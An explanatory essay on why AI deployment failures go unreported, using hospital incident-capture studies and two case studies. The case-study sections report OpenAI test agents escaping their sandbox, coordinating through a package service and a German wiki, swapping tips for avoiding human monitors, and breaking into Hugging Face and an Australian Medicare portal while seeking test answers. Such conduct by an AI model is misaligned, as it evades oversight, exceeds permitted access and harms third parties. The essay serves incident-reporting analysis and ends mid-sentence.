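# Why people who cause AI deployment failures underreport them, and what changes that

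## What goes unreported and how it is measured

Incident reporting is the practice of recording failures and near misses so that other people can prevent a repeat. Airlines and hospitals have done it for decades, and companies that build and sell artificial intelligence are now starting to. Like hospitals, these companies face the problem that the people who see a failure first often tell nobody. Federal investigators found that staff in American hospitals reported about one harmful event in seven. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI companies.

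A *deployment failure* is an event in which an AI system in use harmed someone or could have. The term includes failures during a developer's own live tests, since a system with access to the outside world can hurt strangers even while it is being tested. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose, and a pharmacist catches the error, which a busier pharmacist might have missed.

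Organizations that track AI incidents disagree about whether the pharmacist's catch counts as one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public, crowdsourced collection of AI failures, accepts near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries on policy, counts only harm that happened, and the European Union's AI Act largely does the same for the "serious incidents" it regulates. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires actual harm in three of its four categories. The fourth doesn't, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Two honest people at the same company could therefore disagree about whether an event they both saw should be reported.

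### The people who know, and the three steps

Engineers build and maintain the system and can read its logs. On-call operators respond to alarms and may see a failure before anyone has identified it. The customer's staff, such as nurses at a hospital that bought a diagnostic tool or clerks at a bank that bought a chatbot, see how the output affects people, which the developer's engineers may never see. Red-teamers test an AI system by trying to make it fail. Some work for the developer. Others are independent, so they have no manager inside the company to tell and may never learn what the company did with their findings.

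Developers also run automatic filters on model inputs and outputs, and search stored logs afterwards. These monitors miss a good deal, so people still do a large part of the detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Those incidents included ordinary service faults as well as harm.

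News of a failure usually reaches outsiders in three steps. First, somebody notices the event and recognizes that it matters. That person then makes an *internal report* to a manager, a safety team or a reporting system inside the organization. Finally, the company makes an *outside disclosure* to the people harmed, a regulator, other companies or the public. Some people can skip a step. For example, an independent red-teamer can publish, and a customer's employee can call a journalist. Outsiders who hear nothing cannot tell whether an engineer missed the problem, noticed it but didn't report it, or reported it to a company that didn't disclose it.

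### Why a count of reports is not enough

Counting reports does not measure underreporting, because a team that files none in a year may have a product with no failures or staff who are too afraid to report them.

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote in January that reports of AI-related incidents had risen 50 percent from one year to the next. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* why such a figure alone can't show whether AI has become more dangerous. The number of reports depends on at least three things: how often a system causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely an observer is to notice and report the harm. An increase in any of the three could produce the 50 percent rise.

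What a researcher needs is a second list of failures, one that does not depend on anybody's decision to report. Hospitals have such a list, more or less by accident. Nurses write notes, laboratories file results and pharmacies log drugs in order to treat the patient, and they do so whether or not anyone later fills in an incident form. Reviewers can read those records afterwards, list the harmful events they find, and look up each one in the hospital's reporting system. The share that turns up there is the *capture rate*:

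capture rate = events the reporting system recorded ÷ events that actually happened

The denominator is never perfectly known. Reviewers see only what somebody wrote down, so their list is a minimum.

### What the patient records revealed

Reading every page of every record is slow, so most reviewers use the Global Trigger Tool, which the nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed in 2003. Nurses or pharmacists scan a closed record for "triggers", such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal lab result, or a dose of an antidote. When they find one, they read further to decide whether care harmed the patient and how badly, and a physician checks their conclusions.

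Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, ran this review on 795 randomly chosen adult patients from October 2004. They picked three large American hospitals that had invested heavily in safety and had won outside recognition for it, so if staff reporting worked anywhere, it should have worked there. They also tried a set of federal safety indicators, which search billing codes for signs of harm. The three methods together yielded 393 harmful events. Record review found 354 of them, the billing-code search 35, and the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems 4, or 1 percent. (The 393 is a plain sum, so an event that two methods both caught would count twice. Removing duplicates would hardly move the 1 percent.)

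Voluntary reporting missed most of even the worst cases, according to a breakdown printed in American Medical News (2011). Record review found eight cases of permanent harm, fourteen in which the patient needed a life-saving intervention, and four deaths. The voluntary systems contained two cases of permanent harm and none in the other two categories. At one of the three hospitals, Classen and colleagues also checked each method against a reading of everything on file about the patients. The trigger review identified 94.9 percent of the patients who had suffered at least one harmful event, while the voluntary system identified none of them.

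Three hospitals are a small sample, and large referral centers treat sicker patients than most hospitals do. But Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) got a similar result when they used the same tool across a large health system in Texas, where voluntary reporting or the federal indicators would have picked up fewer than 5 percent of the harmful events that arose in its hospitals.

The best national figures come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which audits federal health programs. Its report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. Coders and nurses screened the patients' records and passed 420 cases to physicians, who identified 302 harmful events.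 Investigators then described each event to the hospital where it happened, 195 hospitals in all, and asked whether any incident reporting system had recorded it. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14 percent). The systems had captured 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

The 14 percent rate is much higher than Classen's 1 percent, and some of the difference may be because HHS OIG counted entries in specialized systems, such as infection-tracking logs, as well as general incident forms. HHS OIG also relied on hospitals to search their own files two years after the event, and it warned that they could have left out some reports because of poor recordkeeping or fear of liability. If so, the true rate was higher than 14 percent, but hospitals would have had to leave out a large number of reports for it to exceed half.

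HHS OIG also asked the hospitals why staff had not reported the other events. For 62 percent of all events, administrators thought staff had not seen anything reportable, for example because there was no visible error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 percent were events that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Falls are a standard target of safety campaigns. None of the 34 hospitals where investigators held interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report.

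These reasons deserve less trust than the capture rate. They come from administrators looking back after two years, and nobody asked the nurses and doctors who had stayed silent. The system has no report whether a nurse saw nothing unusual or recognized the harm and was afraid to report it, and an administrator has some motive to prefer the first explanation.

The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, appeared in July 2025 and used patients discharged in October 2018. Its sample of 770 patients had 299 harmful events, and investigators got answers on 266 of them. Hospitals had captured 94 of those 266 events (35 percent) and missed 49 percent. Investigators could not establish whether hospitals had captured the other 16 percent, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

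HHS OIG read this as a sign of improvement since 2012, and it probably is, but it is not good evidence that staff had become more willing to speak up. The later study counted an event as captured if it appeared in an incident reporting system or any other surveillance system, and hospitals had most often flagged the 94 events through a review of medical records (54 percent) or real-time patient monitoring (40 percent). Hospitals had become better at finding harm without waiting for someone to report it. The published figures do not include how many of the 94 events were first flagged because a person decided to speak up.

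The same investigation offers rare data on the third step, disclosing recorded events outside the organization. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) identified 15 of the 94 captured events that hospitals had to report to state authorities or under the rules of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals had reported 5. They had reported only one of the eight events covered by state rules, and two of the other seven had contributed to a patient's death. The sample of 15 is tiny, HHS OIG counted "don't know" as a no, and some hospitals had misread the criteria rather than ignored them. Hospitals told patients about roughly one third of the harmful events, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

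### A worked example

Suppose a company's AI systems produce 1,000 deployment failures in a year and staff report 140 of them. The capture rate is 14 percent, the same as in American hospitals in 2008. The company then introduces a reform, perhaps a promise not to punish anyone who reports, and staff report 280 failures the next year. Management can't tell from this increase alone whether staff are reporting a larger share of failures, because the total number of failures may also have risen.

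The count has doubled, but all of the following would double it:

| What happened after the reform | Failures that occurred | Reports | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report more, failures unchanged | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |
| Failures double, staff report as before | 2,000 | 280 | 14% |
| Some of each | 1,400 | 280 | 20% |
| Failures soar, staff report less | 4,000 | 280 | 7% |

The reform worked in the first row. In the second, it had no effect and the product got worse. In the last, it may have backfired even though the number of reports rose. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators interviewed by HHS OIG complained that reporting data could be hard to interpret, and the report gave this ambiguity as its example.

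A second review of the records shows whether the company is reporting a larger share of its failures or having more of them. Suppose independent reviewers draw a simple random sample of the year's activity, find 300 failures in it, and look up each one in the reporting system. If 84 are there, the capture rate is 28 percent, and 280 reports imply about 1,000 failures (280 ÷ 0.28). If only 42 are there, the rate is still 14 percent and the company has had about 2,000 failures. With 300 failures in the sample, chance would shift either percentage by four or five points, which is too little to confuse the two.

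The reviewers have to use the same definition of a failure both times, or a change in their standards will look like a change in the staff. Somebody also has to track how much people used the system, because if failures double to 2,000 in a year when use also doubled, the failure rate hasn't changed. Record review is much better at finding harm than near misses, since a mistake that somebody caught in time may leave no trace in the file. The hospital studies counted only patients who came to harm, so none of these capture rates measures the share of near misses that staff report.

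### What can be measured for AI

For AI, the second list hardly exists. Researchers rely instead on public databases, which depend on the press. The AI Incident Database assembles its entries from news and trade reports that people submit and editors check. OECD's *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026) says that the OECD's monitor covers incidents "reported in global mainstream media". A failure enters either collection only after it has passed all three steps, or after a victim or journalist has bypassed them, so a near miss that an on-call operator fixed overnight will not appear.

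The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation's accident records, but aviation has investigators who can examine the wreckage. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers the 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and 4,743 press reports about them. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged incidents that a developer or user of the system publicly acknowledged. Richards and colleagues found such a response for 48 incidents. So even when a failure is already in the news, the people who know the details rarely add them to the record.

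Abraham and colleagues were able to check how much the press misses in one area, self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, those filings showed between 0 and 22 collisions a month, while the AI Incident Database showed between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The database had no self-driving incidents in more than half of the months.

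That comparison is the closest thing to a capture rate for AI, but it is only a rough approximation. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals rather than matching individual crashes, and the two sources cover different events, since the database overrepresents dramatic cases and includes some from outside California. The comparison also tests a public database against California filings that come from the companies themselves, so it cannot detect collisions that a company failed to report.

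*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tests whether companies tell their investors about AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla studied the 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, that they could tie to a company listed in the United States. The incidents involved 21 companies, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three quarters of them. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and special-event reports that the company filed with the securities regulator over the next twelve months.

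The incident itself was identifiable in the company's filings in 4 of 307 cases, or 1.3 percent. In 3 more, the company disclosed a legal consequence, such as an investigation, without identifying the incident behind it. For most of the other 300, the filings contained general language about the risks of AI, but that language fit both the technology and the kind of harm involved in only 84 cases. Specific disclosures tended to involve large sums or formal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from Cruise, its self-driving unit.

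The study shows that securities filings are no substitute for incident reports, because someone who relied on them would have missed nearly all of the AI incidents that were already public. The 1.3 percent is not a sign that companies kept incidents secret, since all 307 had already been in the press. Chincholikar and Chawla also say their result does not show that any company broke a rule. American securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would find important, and a harmful chatbot answer can matter a great deal to the person who received it without affecting Alphabet's share price. The sample also leaves out 243 incidents at private companies and, unavoidably, every failure that never reached the press.

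None of this gives a capture rate for an AI company, and no company appears to have published one. The main obstacle isn't technical, since many AI systems keep logs of what users asked and what the system did, which could serve the same purpose as patient records. Reviewers from outside the product team could search a random sample for triggers, such as a complaint, a refund or a human operator overriding the system, decide which cases were failures, and look for each one in the company's incident tracker. The resulting rate would be less precise than a hospital's, because much of the harm from an AI system happens after the conversation ends and isn't logged. Even a rough rate would be much more useful than a count of reports, though Sidhu and colleagues point out that storing and reading users' data raises privacy problems. For now, the evidence from inside AI companies consists of single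 cases, such as those at OpenAI and Cruise, and the figures on how often people stay silent come from other professions.

There are four main explanations for why people underreport the AI deployment failures they cause. The most familiar is that they fear being punished for reporting, by losing a job, a promotion or a lawsuit. The second is shame, which could stop people from reporting even where no one would punish them, because admitting a failure to colleagues is painful. The third is that people do not recognize what they saw as an incident, or see no use in reporting it. The fourth is that the company may know what happened and gain from not telling outsiders.

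## Two AI failures, from first signal to public disclosure

The escape of OpenAI's test agents in 2026 and the crash of a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 are two of the few AI failures with a public record of who inside the company knew what, and when. Staff noticed trouble early in both cases. The first warnings at OpenAI stalled inside the company. At Cruise, more than a hundred people knew the most serious facts by the morning after the crash, but regulators still received an incomplete account.

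### OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests its unreleased models by running them as *agents*, meaning that a model works through a task in many steps and can use software tools. In July 2026, agents in a test of hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to do this. They were searching for answers to the test, and OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

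Most of what outsiders know about events inside OpenAI comes from the technical report it released on August 26 and a summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their dates are probably reliable, since the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings and Hugging Face could have contradicted errors about its own systems. It is much harder for outsiders to check what people at OpenAI understood at the time.

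OpenAI meant many of the agents to work separately and without internet access. On May 12, one of them left a note for others in an internal service that supplied software packages, and over the next two weeks agents came to use the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had found a way through it to the internet. Around then, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's summary doesn't name the team or anyone it told.

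The next warning came on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and recognized that agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

OpenAI's account of that decision gives no reason for it. The activity may have looked normal, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Or perhaps nobody on call wanted to halt a run that other people were relying on. The staff apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service the day before. OpenAI discovered this only on July 5. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted the June 27 alert among several signs that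 the company missed or failed to act on.

By July 4 the agents were so busy that the service crashed. The next day, responders found evidence of the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on July 7.

According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response on July 5, but the company's on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The second of the three steps, the internal report, therefore failed even though both groups handled incidents for the same company. The leaders dealt with the compromised software in the usual way, by fixing the flaw and telling the vendor. Nobody seems to have told them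 that groups of agents had been cooperating for nearly two months to get around their restrictions.

By July 8, the day after testing resumed, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and some private data.

It is unclear whether a better internal report would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary that they "should have". It did not claim in either document that an earlier response would have stopped the break-in, and the flaw the agents used in July was different from the one OpenAI fixed on July 5. However, the model most responsible for the break-in had been in training during the weeks when the first board and the unapproved internet access were available. OpenAI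 found that behavior of this kind became more common over a training run that contributed to the model, and it thinks that training rewards for similar cheating may have made the model more prone to it. If so, the silence after late May delayed OpenAI's response and also let training continue to reinforce the behavior.

### Five days in July

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had got into its systems. OpenAI, a worried customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own agents.

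Another security alert on July 19 prompted the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, because its own investigation of the same intrusion had found that they were stolen. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

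Whether that was fast depends on the starting date. OpenAI later said that it had investigated immediately and disclosed the next day, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. That is fair if one counts from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. But the disclosure came 24 days after the decision not to stop the test, and about eight weeks after the first sighting. The Hugging Face break-in hadn't yet happened in June, but OpenAI could have disclosed a near miss then, in which agents got past their restrictions and, as far as staff knew, hurt nobody outside.

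### The German wiki and the other sites

In early September, it emerged that other agents had been leaving each other messages, as the Hugging Face agents had. They used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anybody can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents then made more than 15,000. They were working on ordinary tasks that required web research, and they used the wiki to trade answers and tips for avoiding human monitors. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

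In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of OpenAI, dates the agents' first successful edit to May 24 and their busiest period to June 16 to 22. During that period, agents kept writing new pages while a site administrator deleted pages. Visitors from OpenAI internet addresses appeared on June 21 and 22, and the activity then died out.

The Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who uncovered the episode, concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the agents and shut them down. That inference is reasonable, but a log of addresses doesn't identify the visitors or show whom they told. One engineer may have stopped a test that had gone wrong and thought no more about it, or someone may have reported it directly to the company's leaders.

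Two members of the collective, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August while searching for signs of unauthorized agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. They published their findings on September 4, and Reuters ran the story. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day and said that such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). This was about eleven weeks after the visits from OpenAI addresses.

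OpenAI had passed up several chances to mention the wiki. Mowshowitz notes that the company's August 26 report on Hugging Face left it out. The outside reviewers OpenAI invited, from the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, concentrated on one week in July. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said that OpenAI refused to answer. Mowshowitz dates the company's reply to August 31 and calls it a cover-up, arguing that one of the questions rather clearly covered events of this kind.

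Von Arx went further, saying she doubted the Hugging Face break-in would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki episode. This seems too strong. Disclosure in late June might have brought outside pressure to tighten the tests, but OpenAI could have tightened them without going public. For that, the people who had seen the wiki, the people who had seen the message board in May and the staff on call on June 27 needed to share what they knew with each other, and nothing in the public record suggests that they did.

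Within days, researchers had linked agents to at least 12 more websites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described a high school teacher's chemistry wiki with close to 30 edits and an FBI crime-statistics site from which agents pulled data using other people's access keys. The statistics were public, and most of these cases did little harm. The attributions are the researchers' own and rest on traces the agents left behind. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new sites.

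The most serious of the later cases was in Australia. On June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information. In November, the government tabled documents in parliament that show how slowly news of the incident spread, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) laid them out as a timeline.

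OpenAI's security team had documented the event by August 12, after reviewing what the company called "billions" of past agent runs. It emailed the agency that runs the portal four weeks later, on September 10. The message described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office didn't hear for nine days, and the Australian government was responsible for that part of the delay. The government had announced the breach by September 24, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticized OpenAI's response.

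OpenAI told the victim by email and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. The email stated that an OpenAI model had got into the server, which a close reader would have noticed. But an email about a vulnerability is easy to underrate when it arrives among many others like it.

On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, added findings from a search of its own records. It had found unapproved edits by agents that it believed OpenAI had operated, and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. It also found heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

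The cases stopped at different steps:

| Event | First known awareness at OpenAI | Who first told the public | Where the report stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access during tests, from May | Late May | OpenAI, August 5, at a security conference | Second step: leaders did not know on July 5 |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI's role, by OpenAI, July 21 | First step, for about a week |
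| German wiki, May–June | June 21–22, if the visitors were staff | Outside researchers and Reuters, September 4 | Third step, and perhaps the second before it |
| Medicare portal, June 19 | By August 12 | Australian government, by September 24 | First step for up to eight weeks, then the third for four |
| Wikimedia sites, including traffic in May | Unknown | Wikimedia Foundation, October 5 | Unknown |

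### What OpenAI said about its silence

OpenAI's main explanation was that it had classified the two episodes differently. It treated the Hugging Face episode as a security incident that affected another company, and followed its usual procedure for those. It treated the wiki episode as a case of *misalignment*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, and considered it similar to cases it had already described publicly. OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

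The distinction is real, and it could explain the silence even if nobody wanted to hide anything. Security teams have deadlines, contact lists and a habit of notifying victims, while a researcher who finds a model cheating in a new way has an interesting result and may plan to write it up eventually. But the wiki belonged to a third party, and its administrator spent part of June deleting pages that OpenAI's agents kept replacing. A company that sorts incidents by whether they affect third parties should have noticed that this one did.

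The claim about standards is also weaker than it sounds. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. If the report arrived before September 4, somebody at OpenAI had judged the wiki worth reporting to a regulator before the public knew about it. If it arrived afterwards, it may have been a reaction to the press. The lack of a standard means at most that nobody was required to disclose the incident. OpenAI had published other examples of misalignment without a standard, and it released a reporting framework with six new reports on September 16, less than two weeks after the story broke.

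A less innocent explanation came from inside the company. *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier but "kept it under wraps" while executives dealt with the Hugging Face fallout. According to Nolan's summary of the same reporting, unnamed employees said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident."

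That denial is narrower than the allegation, and both could be true, because lawyers can leave an investigation alone while executives ask staff not to talk about it. The employees' account calls for caution because they are anonymous and no document has surfaced to support them, though one would expect people who say they were under pressure to stay anonymous.

The outside review can't settle the question either, because Redwood Research listed the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process as out of scope. The record on motive consists of the company's explanation, a contrary account from unnamed staff and a partial denial. It doesn't show why the on-call staff let the test run on June 27, or whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone who could have acted. Both episodes came before there was any scandal to contain, so a wish to protect the company's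 reputation explains them less well than it explains the company's silence over the summer.

### Cruise, October 2023

The Cruise case is older, and a law firm, a federal regulator and prosecutors have all examined it. Cruise, a General Motors unit, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

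Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had known and what they had told officials. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and reported in January 2024. It found that over 100 employees, including senior leaders, lawyers and members of the government affairs team, knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials began on October 3. News of a failure rarely spreads through a company that fast, and the first two steps went very well.

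Cruise's representatives planned to show officials a video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel found that internet trouble in three of the meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise then made sure to tell them that the car had started moving again with a woman underneath it. The company gave reporters a shorter clip that ended before the dragging. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting a false impression that the Cruise car, rather than the human driver, had caused the accident.

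California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop at their meeting, and that it learned of the rest from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Even if Cruise was right, whether the department learned the most important fact about the crash depended on the quality of a video call.

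The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, first within a day and then in more detail after ten. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports, and a bad connection can't explain that omission. In a consent order of September 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million, produce a plan to correct its reporting and accept closer supervision for at least two years.

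In a November 2024 agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000, and prosecutors would drop the charge if the company kept to the terms for three years. Cruise had already settled with California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, for $112,500.

These fines add up to a little over $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise lost far more in other ways. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the next month the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. The crash alone would have caused some of this, and there is no reliable way to tell how much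 the incomplete accounts added.

Investigators had much better access to Cruise's staff than anyone has had to OpenAI's, and they still reached different conclusions about motive. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that employees had set out to mislead officials. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to an offense that requires intent to impede or influence an investigation.

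The admission deserves more weight because Cruise was paying Quinn Emanuel, while prosecutors could compel evidence and had no reason to protect the company. Still, companies sign such agreements partly to avoid a trial, and an admission by a company doesn't establish what each employee was thinking. Most of the hundred or so people who knew about the dragging had no part in the meetings or the written reports. An engineer who had watched the full video that morning could easily have assumed that the regulators had watched it too.

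## The view that people fear punishment

Safety researchers have blamed underreporting on fear for longer than on any other cause, though nothing on the public record shows an employee at OpenAI or Cruise keeping quiet out of fear. A report links a person by name to a failure that would usually have brought them no penalty if they had stayed silent. Whoever reads it may be able to fire them or take away their license, and in rare cases the report can help send them to prison.

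Lucian Leape, a Harvard surgeon who helped found the modern patient-safety movement, told Congress in 1997 that the greatest obstacle to preventing medical errors was that "we punish people for making mistakes." Leape thought that punishment can't prevent slips, because nobody decides to make one, and that it teaches staff to hide them from the people who could redesign the work.

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents, contrasted a "person approach", which attributes errors to carelessness or forgetfulness, with a "system approach", which looks for the conditions that made the error likely. Reason thought managers were drawn to the person approach because blaming someone is satisfying and protects the institution. He still wanted to keep some blame, because staff would rightly object if a colleague who came to work drunk got the same amnesty as one who misread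 a label. He argued for a *just culture*, in which people trust that an honest report is safe and also know which behavior is unacceptable.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned this into rules that a hospital manager could apply. Someone who makes an honest error gets support. Someone who takes a risk without recognizing it, often because the whole team does the same, gets coaching. Punishment is for people who consciously disregard a serious risk or intend harm. The size of the harm isn't supposed to affect the response. At an AI company, an engineer who mistypes a setting would get support, and one who skips a check that everybody skips near a deadline would get coaching. An engineer who switches off a monitor, knowing that patients depend on it, would face punishment.

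People must decide whether to report a failure before a manager decides whether to coach or punish them, a decision that depends on what the manager thinks they knew. Voluntary reporting therefore relies on trust that nobody will hold a report against the person who made it, as Paradiso (2022) points out in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*.

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School looked for that trust within the team, where a company's written policy may have little effect. A ward manager can still shout at people when the hospital's handbook contains Marx's rules. Edmondson's term *psychological safety* means a team's shared belief that members can admit error or raise problems without punishment or humiliation.

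### Edmondson's eight hospital units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) tested whether well-run hospital units make fewer drug errors. Members of eight units filled in a questionnaire about their nurse manager, their working relationships and their unit's performance. Over about six months, investigators looked for drug errors in the same units by reading charts and talking to staff.

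Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but detected error rates were higher where members rated their manager and their unit more highly. She proposed that a detected error rate has "at least two influences", the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness to report may matter more where errors have serious consequences. The higher rates therefore need not mean that good leadership was bad for patients.

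To check, she sent an assistant who didn't know the error rates to observe the units and interview people. The assistant's ranking of the units from most to least open closely matched their ranking by detected errors. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that nurse managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* quotes nurses from the two units where staff hardly ever reported errors. One said that "heads will roll", and another said that "you get put on trial".

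With only eight units, chance or two unusual wards could produce most of the pattern. The study also had no complete list of errors independent of what staff chose to say, so it couldn't calculate a capture rate. The open units may really have made more errors, perhaps because their patients were sicker and took more drugs. Edmondson's reading is still more plausible, since the observer's ranking and the nurses' own words both support it. But the study is better evidence that a low error count can mislead than of how much fear reduces reporting.

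Fear varied between units in the same hospital, and Edmondson attributed this to particular doctors and nurse managers rather than the culture of the whole organization. If AI companies are similar, a survey that finds the average employee comfortable speaking up could miss a team whose members are afraid to.

### How one prosecution can silence many nurses

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, overrode the safeguards on an electronic medicine cabinet and took out a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative. She gave it to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, who died. Vaught reported the error promptly, as the hospital required. The hospital fired her eight days later, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney, 2024). She also lost her license.

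In March 2022, a jury convicted RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and of abuse or neglect of an impaired adult. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses make exit plans after RaDonda Vaught's conviction* reported that she faced up to eight years in prison. She received three years' probation.

Prosecutors argued that Vaught's error was more than an ordinary slip because she had missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of a lesser homicide charge. Marx would start to punish at roughly the point of recklessness, so the jury convicted her of homicide for conduct that fell below his threshold. Her second conviction is harder to reconcile with an honest error. Her own report did not lead directly to the prosecution, since government investigators learned of the case through an anonymous tip the following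 year. Few nurses who read the headlines would have known that, and what they saw was a colleague who had admitted a mistake and been taken to court.

A nurse who thinks only of her own interests has a reason to report an error when:

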